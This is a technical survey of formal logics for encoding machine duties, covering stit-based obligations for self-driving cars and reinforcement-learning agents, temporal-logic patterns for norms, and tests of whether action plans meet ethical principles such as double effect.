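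The same example produces a contrary-to-duty obligation without a special rule. If the car pulls out anyway, the values at the next moment favour getting back into its own lane, so it now ought to do that. But a violation can also end a duty. Suppose someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) prove that they ought to go tomorrow if today's action was optimal. After a suboptimal action, a different course of action may be best, so the duty can lapse even though the person could still fulfil it.

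### Rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division. RSS consists of rules that are supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Two of the six rules, on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents without causing others, were too vague to formalise. The other four are:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
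- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- A car that wants to change lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap.

The first rule has two plausible translations. The formula ought(car, ¬hit) holds only if every optimal action guarantees that the car hits nobody from behind, and over a long horizon hardly any action guarantees that. The alternative, ought(car, ¬dstit(car, hit)), requires the car not to choose an action that makes an avoidable collision certain. A car can nearly always comply, but it still complies if it chooses an action that makes a collision 99 per cent likely.

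For the third rule, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first tried a duty not to proceed unless everybody else gives way, which means the car ought to see to it that either it stays put or everybody else gives way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stay put, only the second option remains, so it ought to make everybody else give way. They replaced the formula with a duty never to proceed without having been granted right of way, but this has the same either/or form, so a sliding car ought to see to it that it has right of way. They also added a duty for the drivers as a group to give somebody right of way, since otherwise they could all wait forever.

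The 2020 paper states the rule about gaps as an obligation not to insist on waiting for right of way, so a cautious car that insists on waiting breaks the rule. The 2021 paper changes the obligation to a permission not to insist, which is closer to "need not wait".

The most serious consequence is that RSS, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret it, would allow a self-driving car to bring about an accident between other cars. RSS doesn't hold the car responsible for such an accident. Let φ be the accident. The car refrains from causing it if dstit(car, ¬dstit(car, φ)) is true. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing the car to refrain from refraining, which in stit logic is equivalent to dstit(car, φ). Their examples are a car that brakes repeatedly until the cars behind it collide, and one that darts across two lanes and startles another driver into a crash. The proof doesn't fully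 cover these examples, because dstit(car, φ) requires the accident to happen on every history that the car's action leaves open, whereas repeated braking usually just makes a collision more likely.

### Checking which duties a controller has

Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them. In a *stit automaton*, each transition also has an action and a weight, and a rule combines the weights along a run into the value of a history. For example, the weights could be times to collision, and the value could be the shortest time on the run. To find out whether ought(car, φ) holds in a given state, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program takes these steps:

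1. For each available action, build a copy of the automaton that has to start with that action.
2. Compute the highest and lowest values of any run of each copy.
3. Discard an action if its highest value is below another action's lowest value.
4. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker to determine whether every run satisfies φ.
5. Answer "yes" only if all the remaining actions pass.

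The running time grows linearly with the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula. Step 3 compares whole ranges of values, so the program would keep both actions in the first highway example and miss the duty to wait. A "yes" means only that the car has the duty, which it may still violate.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a published controller for entering and leaving a highway. The program found no duty to avoid collisions in any state except the one where the car has given up entering. Another driver can always run into the car, so no action guarantees safety. They accept this result because avoiding collisions is a task for all the drivers together. The result is still awkward, since most people would say that a driver ought to avoid collisions even if other drivers can make that impossible.

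They then modified the controller so that the other driver normally avoids the car, and the two crash only if that driver is aggressive and the car doesn't yield. With a large weight on yielding, the car had a duty not to collide in the next step. With other weights, yielding and not yielding were both optimal, so the car was permitted to drive aggressively and no longer had a duty not to collide. In a further test, making courteous cruising the best option removed an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early.

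### Expected values

Dominance often leaves several actions optimal. If the designer knows the probabilities, the agent can compare expected values instead. In the second highway example, let *p* be the probability that the other driver makes room. Waiting has an expected value of 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, and merging has an expected value of 6*p*. Merging is better once *p* exceeds 0.5. At *p* = 0.6 the values are 3.4 and 3.6, so the car ought to merge, although merging has a 40 per cent chance of the worst outcome.

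Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply this idea to agents that learn from rewards. Their *expected act utilitarianism* gives each action K a quality

Q(K) = Σ P(m′ | m) · max Q(K′),

where the sum covers the moments m′ that may follow the current moment m, and the maximum covers the actions K′ available at m′. An agent ought to bring about whatever all its highest-quality actions guarantee. The guarantee can include a probability, as in "avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75". If an MDP generates the tree, the optimal actions are the same ones that standard planning algorithms find.

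Q is calculated as if the agent will act well later, but the duty covers only what an optimal action guarantees, whatever the agent does afterwards. Suppose one action is worth 7.5, and another leads to a second choice between a safe result worth 10 and a gamble worth 6.8. The second action is optimal, but the agent has no duty yet to bring about the safe result, because it could still choose the gamble. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a *strategic* duty, which covers everything that all optimal policies guarantee, including the safe result in this example. Their checker for strategic duties can handle MDPs with tens of thousands of states.

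### Improving a policy under a duty

The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, so the best policy takes the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground, but the rewards don't reflect this. They therefore write this duty by hand instead of deriving it, and a second algorithm adjusts the policy until it complies.

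Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a formula such as "with a probability of at least λ, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". This probability is measured from the start state. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Begin with a policy that satisfies the formula.
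2. At each state, compute the probability of success (of meeting the "until" condition) after each available action, assuming that the agent follows the current policy afterwards.
3. Keep the actions for which this probability is at least λ. If success is impossible from that state, keep them all.
4. Switch to the kept action with the highest expected reward if it improves on the current one.
5. Stop when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

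Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the resulting policy satisfies the formula and is a *local* optimum, meaning that no change at a single state would raise the reward without violating the formula. A policy that differs from it at several states may be better.

The proof has a gap because step 3 tests the probability from the current state, but the formula concerns the probability from the start state. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the agent gets from the start to state *s* with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches a dead end. At *s*, a cautious action succeeds with probability 0.9 and a more rewarding one with probability 0.5. The cautious policy complies, since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is above λ. The more rewarding action passes the test at *s*, so the algorithm switches to it, and the probability from the start falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Checking the probability from the start state before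 each switch would prevent this.

The published tests use two tiny MDPs, so that a brute-force search can find the best policy for comparison. On the one with four states, the algorithm found the best policy for both formulas that Makarova and Abbas tried. The other has six states and models a robot on a grid. When the robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. Occasional random switches can keep the algorithm from getting stuck like this, but the theorem then no longer applies. When the robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85, the best rate of random switching led to the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

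### Errors in the utilities

If duties come from utilities, a mistake in the utilities becomes a mistake in the duties. A delivery robot whose rewards reflect only speed has a duty to go fast and may have none to slow down for pedestrians. An agent that always acts optimally meets all its derived duties by definition, so this robot could meet all of its duties without ever slowing down for pedestrians.

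Shea-Blymyer and Abbas see an advantage in using a model checker to turn weights into duties, because people can read and criticise duties but can't easily tell from a table of weights how a car will behave. In the highway tests, an engineer could see that a set of weights had removed the duty not to collide, and correct the weights. This works only for duties the engineer thinks to check, and it requires a standard that doesn't come from the weights.

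Makarova and Abbas point out that some requirements on whole histories don't correspond to any sum of rewards for single steps. The designer could instead assign utilities to histories directly, but would then need a criterion for which histories are good, and that criterion would have to be a logical formula. Deriving the duty from these utilities would only give back the formula the designer started with. Their algorithm takes the formula as given and never uses such utilities, so it would work equally well for somebody who rejects utilitarianism.

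Stit logic can also do without utilities, and van Berkel and Lyon published such a version in 2019. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) gives another reason for dropping them. The utilitarian definition builds in a minimal version of the principle that "ought" implies "can" and makes the weaker and stronger versions that philosophers defend cumbersome to express.

### Agents with limited knowledge

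Correct utilities are still not enough if the agent doesn't know which situation it is in. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss three puzzles by Horty. Somebody hides a coin, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. The payoffs in euros are:

| Puzzle | Correct bet | Wrong bet | No bet | Objective duty | Subjective duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
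| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | gamble and win | neither to gamble nor to refrain |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | neither to gamble nor to refrain | refrain |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | gamble and win | gamble |

The *objective* duty is Horty's original one, which depends on which side of the coin is actually up. In the first puzzle, the correct bet is the only optimal action whichever side is up, so the agent knows that it ought to gamble, although it may lose the 5 euros it could have had for certain. In the third puzzle, the agent knows that it ought to win but cannot knowingly do so.

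For the *subjective* duty, one action dominates another only if it is at least as good in every situation the agent can't rule out, and better in some. In the second puzzle, refraining pays 10 euros wherever the coin lies, so it dominates both bets. In the third, each bet dominates refraining but neither dominates the other, so the agent has a subjective duty to gamble but not to win. The distinction also matters for blame. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen would excuse a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but doesn't know how.

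*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) motivates a logic of expected value with the miners' puzzle, in which subjective dominance still gives no useful answer. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. The shafts are about to flood, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft where the miners are, but no action subjectively dominates another, so they have no subjective duty to choose any particular one.

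Cignarale's logic gives equal weight to every world the agent considers possible. If the value is the number of survivors, blocking either shaft saves 5 miners on average and blocking neither saves 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If evidence made it more than 90 per cent likely that the miners were in shaft A, blocking that shaft would save more on average, but equal weights can't represent such evidence. Cignarale leaves probabilities to later work. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen had already used conditional probabilities in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), which they describe as a first step towards a theory in which agents can revise their beliefs and obligations.

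## Translating duties into temporal logic

A planner can use a duty only as a test that some histories pass and others fail. A duty such as "O clean" can hold whether or not the robot cleans, so a translation into temporal logic drops the obligation operator O and keeps the condition that fulfills the duty. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) write the norms of a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot this way in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* and treat every formula as implicitly obligatory.

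### Patterns for common duties

| Kind of duty | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standing prohibition | Never get damaged | G¬damaged |
| Conditional prohibition | Don't talk while a person is speaking | G(speaking → ¬talk) |
| Conditional duty | Clean up any mess | G(mess → F¬mess) |
| Duty with a deadline | Help within two steps of detecting a threat to life | G(threat → (X help ∨ XX help)) |
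| Duty to ask first | Do nothing dangerous before a human approves | (¬danger U approved) ∨ G¬danger |
| Duty to repair | Destroy any data collected without a court order | G((collect ∧ ¬order) → F destroy) |

The choice between G and F depends on a distinction that *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) takes from work on business rules. An agent must satisfy a *maintenance* obligation at every moment it is in force, and an *achievement* obligation at least once in that time. Kasenberg and Scheutz write their robot's cleaning duty as a maintenance obligation, G roomsClean. A simulated person makes messes at random, and the first mess makes this formula permanently false, however fast the robot cleans. The conditional duty in the table avoids this problem.

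Their rule about talking requires the robot to stay silent *until* the person stops speaking, which means that the person must eventually stop. A robot that listens to somebody who never finishes therefore breaks the rule, like the robot waiting outside the bedroom. The version in the table does not require the person to stop.

Deadlines are easy to get wrong too. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes training AI systems with ethical properties that a program can check, and it borrows notation from PSL, a language for specifying hardware. Its rule for emergencies uses the operator next_a[1..2] to require assistance within a window of two steps. In standard PSL, next_a means that the condition holds at *every* step in the window, so the rule would require the robot to help twice. The operator for at least one step is next_e.

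The "ask first" formula lets a single approval cover every later dangerous action. Drechsler and Plump suggest a more flexible method, in which a separate state machine tracks a proposition *authorized* and can also withdraw an approval. The rule is then G(danger → authorized).

### When the plan ends too early

The rule about closing an external door in cold weather, G((cold ∧ ajar) → X¬ajar), uses the **strong** next operator, which is always false at the last moment of a plan. The **weak** next operator, defined as ¬X¬*φ*, is always true there. Suppose that it is cold and the door is shut at time 0, and that *skip* is an action that changes nothing:

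| Plan | Door at times 0, 1, 2 | Strong next | Weak next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | shut, open | violates | passes |
| *open, close* | shut, open, shut | passes | passes |
| *open, skip* | shut, open, open | violates | violates |
| *skip* | shut, shut | passes | passes |

A planner that uses the weak version could technically comply by ending its plan as soon as the door is open. The strong version is the same except that it also forbids plans that end with the door open in the cold.

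The strong version is right if the plan covers the robot's whole task. If the robot plans in short stretches, the weak version may be better, because a robot that has just opened the door hasn't yet done anything wrong. The next stretch then begins with the door open in the cold, and the rule requires the robot to shut it with its first action.

This works because the formula refers to an open door, not to the act of opening one. A more literal translation is G((cold ∧ ¬ajar ∧ X ajar) → XX¬ajar), which applies only when the door changes from shut to open. If the robot opens the door at the end of one stretch, the next stretch contains no opening, so the duty to shut the door does not carry over. But the first formula also makes the robot responsible for a door that the resident left open.

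Even specialists make mistakes in this notation. The definition of G printed in Grandi and colleagues' paper lacks a negation. Taken literally, G¬injured would require that somebody be injured at every moment.

### The plan of doing nothing

Suppose a robot has a hundred prohibitions of the form G¬*p*, where each *p* is false at the start and only the robot's own action can make it true. A plan that consists entirely of *skip* satisfies all of them, because it never makes any *p* true. It also satisfies every duty to repair the robot's own wrongs, since there are none.

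A prohibition on an outcome can require a robot to act. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot must not injure people or allow them to be injured, and their formula forbids the injury itself. If somebody is about to walk into a room with a harmful mess, the robot may violate the formula by staying idle but does not violate it if it warns the person. But in a model where nothing changes unless the robot acts, an idle robot satisfies every prohibition on outcomes that haven't occurred yet.

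*A semantic framework for socially adaptive agents* (2015) deals with the same problem for agents that adopt new norms, written in LTL, while they run. Under a weak notion of compliance, an agent may abort its execution to prevent a violation. A stronger notion is defined over infinite histories, so an agent can't escape its duties by stopping. The paper proves that strong compliance can't be guaranteed for every agent and every set of norms, then looks for conditions under which it can. A designer who works with finite plans can block the idle plan more simply by adding a goal or a positive duty such as F parcel.

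### Can temporal logic express norms?

Governatori argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the charge of collecting it.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

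Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The second section excuses the collection of personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information is illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

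To translate the Act, he uses G for prohibitions. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, and the negation of G¬*personal* is F *personal*, so he uses F for permissions. A duty to repair needs more care. The obvious condition for it, "collection is forbidden and the company collects", becomes G¬*personal* ∧ *personal*, which can never be true. He therefore defines a temporal version of the operator ⊗. The formula *φ* ⊗ *ψ* is true if *φ* always holds, or if *φ* fails at some moment and *ψ* holds then or later. The Act becomes:

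- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- N2: order → F personal
- N3: G¬personal → G¬medical
- N4: F personal → F medical

The company's history satisfies all four formulas, so it counts as compliant even though it is illegal. N1 is true because the company destroyed the information, and N2 because there was no court order. N3 is true because the company did collect personal information, which makes the "if" part false. N4 is true because the company also collected medical information.

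Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that this translation is at fault. Under it, N2 requires a company with a court order to collect the information eventually, so a company that never uses its order breaks the rule. N4 requires anyone who collects personal information to collect medical information too. The mistake is to treat the negation of G¬*personal* as a permission. G¬*personal* is true of any history in which nobody collects the information, whether or not a ban is in force, so its negation means that somebody collects it, not that collecting it is allowed.

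Alechina and colleagues give one formula for each kind of history instead:

| History | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

Every history satisfies exactly one of the three, and the company's history satisfies the last, as the lawyers said it should. Alechina and colleagues add that a better translation would replace "eventually destroy" with "not read until destroyed", and that a real law would set a time limit.

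Governatori had conceded in advance that his example defeats only one translation. He objects to translations like this one because people have to work out which histories are legal before they can write the formulas. The table partly supports him. The third section of the Act depends on whether the company is *permitted* to collect personal information, but the formulas mention only the court order, so somebody had to infer that a court order is the only source of permission. If parliament later allowed collection with the customer's consent, a designer would have to find and change every formula that relied on this inference. With defeasible rules, the designer would add one rule, and the permission to collect medical information would follow from it.

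So LTL can separate legal histories from illegal ones, which is all a planner needs, but it can't derive the permissions that determine which histories are legal. In a later talk, Governatori restated his position, saying that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or leads to outcomes that conflict with the law. Alechina and colleagues' formulas avoid the conflict with the law but still miss some aspects of normative reasoning. A designer can partly work around this by introducing a proposition *allowed*, which other software updates in the way that Drechsler and Plump's state machine updates *authorized*, but that software then has to do the normative reasoning.

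### Duties that survive a violation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object to temporal logic on different grounds. "Always *p*" implies *p*, so if "always" meant "obligatory", agents would do everything they ought to do. "Always *p*" also contradicts "not *p*", and anything follows from a contradiction, so temporal logic alone can't be used to determine what an agent should do after it violates a duty.

The first point is no threat to a planner that uses formulas as tests, since it never assumes that the formula is true. The second describes a real loss. In their example of a car that pulls out into the oncoming lane, the duty to return follows from the values of the possible futures. In temporal logic, a designer has to foresee the violation and write two formulas:

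- G¬out (never enter the oncoming lane)
- G(out → (X¬out ∨ XX¬out)) (if in the oncoming lane, leave it within two steps)

The designer must also keep the two formulas separate. If a planner combines them into a single goal, a car that pulls out fails that goal whether or not it returns, so the goal does not favor returning. If the planner evaluates them separately, a car that returns violates only the first formula, while one that stays out violates both.

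Repeated violations cause a similar difficulty. Once the car has pulled out, G¬out is false of the whole history, whatever the car does next. The duty to stay in lane still applies, but the formula no longer distinguishes between good and bad behaviour. The planner has to count the moments at which the car is out, or penalise the agent for each step at which it suspends a norm, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do.

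A duty that continues after a missed deadline also needs an extra formula. A robot that fails to help within two steps has violated G(threat → (X help ∨ XX help)), and that formula does not require it to help at the third step. Adding G(threat → F help) keeps the duty in force. The designer has to decide case by case whether to add it, because some duties, such as delivering a birthday cake, end at the deadline.

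### Logics with both kinds of operator

Some logicians keep the deontic operators and add temporal ones. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that separating the times at which duties apply is also a popular approach to Chisholm's paradox. This helps less when, for example, a surgeon must tell the patient *before* operating.

*Normative temporal logic*, which Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues introduced in 2007, starts from computation tree logic (CTL). CTL describes a branching future with the operators A ("on every path") and E ("on some path"). Normative temporal logic replaces them with an obligation operator and a permission operator, which ignore every path that uses a forbidden transition. The designer chooses which transitions to forbid but must leave at least one allowed in every state. "O G¬out" means that the car stays in its lane on every path that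 obeys the rules. This can be true even if the car actually pulls out, and it can be true again once the car is back. "P F kitchen" means that the robot can get to the kitchen without breaking a rule.

Normative temporal logic also helps to explain Governatori's Privacy Act paradox. He suspects that the paradox affects any logic, including SDL, in which an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one legal situation. If an excused violation counts as legal, the violation itself becomes permitted. A designer could define a strict set of forbidden transitions that includes all unauthorised collection, and a lenient set that tolerates it if the company destroys the information at once. Under the lenient set, collecting personal information is permitted, so the third section of the Act would wrongly allow the collection of medical information. The designer should therefore use the strict set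 to determine permissions and the lenient set only to decide whether the company has an excuse.

A simpler method is to remove the forbidden transitions from the model and then use ordinary CTL. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, do this for an unmanned aircraft that has to get past obstacles and take off. They label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, the aircraft must take off if nothing is in its way, and it must not turn right into an obstacle. Their program starts with transitions between all pairs of states and replaces each forbidden one with a loop that leaves the aircraft where it is. They then use the model checker NuSMV to check queries such as "is there a path on which the aircraft eventually takes off?" Each of the six queries took 41 to 116 milliseconds with 3 to 40 obstacles.

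None of these queries checks an obligation. The take-off query, EF takeoff, shows only that the aircraft *can* meet its duty. To show that it will, the designer would have to check that it takes off on every path (AF takeoff). This check would fail if the aircraft could reach one of the loops before taking off, because it could then stay there forever. Ghosh and Smith acknowledge that their method needs to know only which actions are forbidden, so it has the same weakness as a list of prohibitions. The run times are also weak evidence that the method scales, since each obstacle adds little to a small model.

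### Checking classifiers for fairness

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (T.V. and Rao, 2025) combines SDL with LTL and quantifiers such as "for every system". Each moment has its own relation between worlds and their ideal alternatives, and O*φ* is true at a moment if *φ* is true at that moment in all the ideal worlds. "G O fair" means that fairness is a duty at every moment, while "O G fair" means that there is a duty now to be fair forever. Neither implies the other, because the ideal worlds can change over time. A violation in the actual world doesn't cancel the duty.

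T.V. and Rao's axioms about fairness don't use the deontic operators. They use temporal operators and predicates such as "is ethical", "is fair" and "is biased". One axiom is that an ethical system is always fair, and another is that an unfair system is biased. T.V. and Rao explain that such axioms describe an ideal system that meets its obligations by definition. Ordinary temporal logic with quantifiers could express the same axioms.

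Two of the formulas don't match the accompanying explanations. T.V. and Rao want to rule out *intermittent* fairness, so a system that loses its fairness must regain it permanently. They write this as F fair ∧ G(¬fair U fair). But "¬fair U fair" is true whenever the system is fair now or at some later time, so the formula requires only that fairness keep returning. A lender that discriminated every other day would satisfy it. The correct formula is FG fair, which means the system is always fair from some moment on. Their theorem is still valid, but only because they already assume that ethical systems are always fair.

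T.V. and Rao intend their other formula to express that fairness in training doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment. But ¬G(fair_train → fair_deploy) means that at some moment the system is fair in training and unfair in deployment. If unfairness in deployment makes a system unfair, this axiom and the axiom that ethical systems are always fair together imply that no system is ethical. Governatori's translation of permission has the same flaw. LTL describes a single history, so a designer who tries to express that something may happen can easily write a formula that means it will. T.V. and Rao chose linear time for its simplicity, but a branching logic could express the possibility directly.

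They applied the framework to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. Using an automated theorem prover, they found that both systems violated some key properties for fairness and non-discrimination but satisfied others. These results depend on their definition of a fair system as one that doesn't consider sensitive attributes, such as gender, in its decisions. They acknowledge that other definitions exist and can conflict with theirs. The temporal operators matter little for a classifier that never changes, because it either always uses such an attribute or never does, but they matter more for a system that its developers keep retraining.

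Combined logics have fewer tools than LTL and CTL. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list only a few implemented checkers, including MCMAS. Researchers can instead write requirements in a combined logic and check them in a simpler one. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) does this for research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. Its requirements come partly from an ethics review and a data protection assessment. The researchers write them with deontic and temporal operators, then compile them into logical constraints for the checker.

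## Judging finished plans by ethical principles

A planner can use a temporal formula to check whether anyone gets injured during a plan. The formula doesn't show whether the robot caused the injury, whether the robot needed the injury to reach its goal, or whether another plan would have prevented it. Many ethical theories depend on these distinctions.

One way to apply ethical theories is to have an ordinary planner find a plan without any ethical rules and then test that plan. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines such tests for six ethical principles. The tests apply to whole plans because a utilitarian robot that judged each action separately could never make things temporarily worse, even when a much better outcome depended on it.

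### A planning model with moral values

In Lindner and colleagues' model, a state gives every variable a value, and a *fact* is one variable with one value, such as "the lever points left". The agent's actions have preconditions and effects. The agent can always choose the empty action, which changes nothing. Events, such as a tram moving along its track, happen at set times whatever the agent does.

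The designer then supplies a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. The designer can set an action's utility independently of the utilities of its effects, so lying can count as bad even when all its effects are good.

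Their first example is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The goal is for the five to survive. If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the tram enters the side track at time 1 and kills the one person at time 2. Each survivor adds 1 to the utility and each death subtracts 1, so the final state has utility 5 − 1 = 4. If the bystander doesn't pull the lever, the utility is 1 − 5 = −4.

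In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge so that his body stops the tram. The final states again have utilities of 4 and −4. But Lindner and colleagues assign a utility of −1 to pushing the man and 0 to pulling a lever.

### Six tests

| Principle | A plan passes if |
|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions has a negative utility |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has a higher utility than its final state |
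| Do no harm | every bad fact in its final state would still hold if the agent left out any selection of the plan's actions |
| Asimov's first law | no other course of action would avoid any of the bad facts in its final state |
| Do no instrumental harm | no bad fact in its final state is a means to the goal |
| Double effect | it meets the five conditions below |

Asimov's first law comes from Isaac Asimov's robot stories and forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad consequences. Lindner and colleagues translate it into five conditions:

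1. The plan passes the deontological test.
2. At least one fact in the goal is good.
3. No fact in the goal is bad.
4. The plan does no instrumental harm.
5. The final state has a utility above zero.

The last condition is weaker than utilitarianism, because a better state may be within reach. The tests disagree about the two trolley cases:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Leave the lever alone |
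|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | passes | fails | passes |
| Utilitarianism | passes | passes | fails |
| Do no harm | fails | fails | passes |
| Asimov's first law | fails | fails | fails |
| Do no instrumental harm | passes | fails | passes |
| Double effect | passes | fails | fails |

Leaving the lever alone is not strictly a plan, since it doesn't reach the goal, but the tests still apply to it. It fails the double-effect test because its utility is −4. Pushing the man has a utility of 4 but fails the same test because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is a means to saving the five. Many people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man. Of the six tests, only double effect, deontology and the ban on instrumental harm give the same verdicts.

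Asimov's first law forbids every option, because each leads to a death that another would avoid. A robot that acted only on permitted plans would do nothing, which the law also forbids.

The utilitarian test is demanding in a different way, because it compares the final state with every state the agent could have reached, however irrelevant to its task. If watered plants have positive utility, a robot that only fetches a parcel fails the test when it could also have watered the plants. The deontological test only looks up each action in a table of numbers. It has no counterpart to the conditions and exceptions of deontic logic, so a designer who wants to permit lying in an emergency has to define emergency lying as a separate action.

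### When a plan causes harm

To test whether a plan caused a bad fact, Lindner and colleagues replace some of the plan's actions with the empty action and simulate the rest. The simulation skips any later action whose precondition no longer holds. The plan caused the bad fact if some choice of replacements makes that fact false in the final state.

Removing one action at a time isn't enough to find out which actions caused a harm. Suppose a robot leaves two taps running, and either would flood the bathroom by itself. If we remove only one action, the bathroom still floods, so neither action seems to have caused the flood. We have to remove both to prevent it.

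The test must also consider removing only some of the plan's actions. Suppose a robot frees a trapped person and then locks them in again. Without the whole plan, the person would have been trapped anyway. But if we remove only the second action, the person goes free, so the plan fails the test. An earlier do-no-harm rule by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (1994) allows harm in the final state if it was already there at the start.

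The test checks only the final state for harm, so a robot that injures somebody and then heals them passes. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true. This has much the same effect as the temporal formula G¬injured.

Harm that was going to happen anyway is a harder problem. Suppose a patient will die of an illness before the plan ends, and the robot kills the patient in its first step. The fact "the patient is dead" holds in the final state whichever actions we remove from the plan, so the plan passes. It would fail if the designer had included a fact such as "the patient was dead by noon", but the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

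### Means and side effects

We test for instrumental harm by deleting effects instead of actions. A bad fact is a means to the goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the actions makes the goal fail. In the footbridge case, the bad effect of pushing is that the man is dead on the track. If we delete that effect, he stays on the bridge, the tram kills the five, and the goal fails. In the lever case, the five still survive if we delete the one person's death, so that death is only a side effect.

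An earlier definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) relied on the order of actions. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and after him Alice. Because serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, the earlier definition wrongly counts Bob's wish for tea as a means to Alice's having tea. The counterfactual test avoids this mistake because Alice still gets her tea if we delete Bob's wish.

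A plan can violate a ban on instrumental harm even if it satisfies a ban on all harm, which sounds stricter. Suppose a robot breaks a window to get into a house, and a storm would have broken the same window before the plan ended. Under the ban on all harm, the robot did no harm, because the window would have ended up broken anyway. But the robot couldn't have got in without breaking it, so the broken window was a means to its goal, and the plan violates the ban on instrumental harm.

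Whether the man's death counts as a means depends on how the designer divides the world into facts. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact for "dead on the track". A designer could equally well use separate facts for his position and his death. If we then delete only his death, his body still lands on the track and stops the tram, so his death is no longer a means. The double-effect test would still reject the plan, but only because the designer gave pushing a utility of −1.

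Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home in which the choice of facts caused trouble in practice. The home had to evacuate its residents during a fire at night and turn on the lights so that they could see. The developers gave the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and the residents' safety a utility of 10. They used a version of double effect for single decisions, which rejected the evacuation because having the lights on counted as bad and was a means to getting people out. The printed model also breaks the rule against intending anything bad, since it lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning them on.

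Dennis and Fisher report that the system's developers couldn't agree on a solution. They now lean towards making the use of electricity a separate consequence of the lights being on. It would then be a side effect, because using electricity is not itself a means of escape. This is sensible, but the same change turns the big man's death into a side effect. A designer needs a reason for separating the facts in one case and not in the other, and the principle of double effect doesn't supply one.

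### How hard the tests are

The deontological test takes time proportional to the length of the plan. The others can take much longer:

| Tests | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Deontology | polynomial |
| Do no harm, do no instrumental harm, double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism, Asimov's first law | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm test is co-NP-complete. A plan's failure is easy to confirm once somebody has found the reason, which consists of a bad fact and a list of actions to remove, because a single simulation can check it. To show that a plan passes, a program may have to rule out every possible list, and a plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ of them, or about a billion. Lindner and colleagues prove that the test is co-NP-complete by turning a Boolean puzzle into a plan in which each variable has an action that makes it true. Choosing which actions to remove is then the same as choosing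 truth values.

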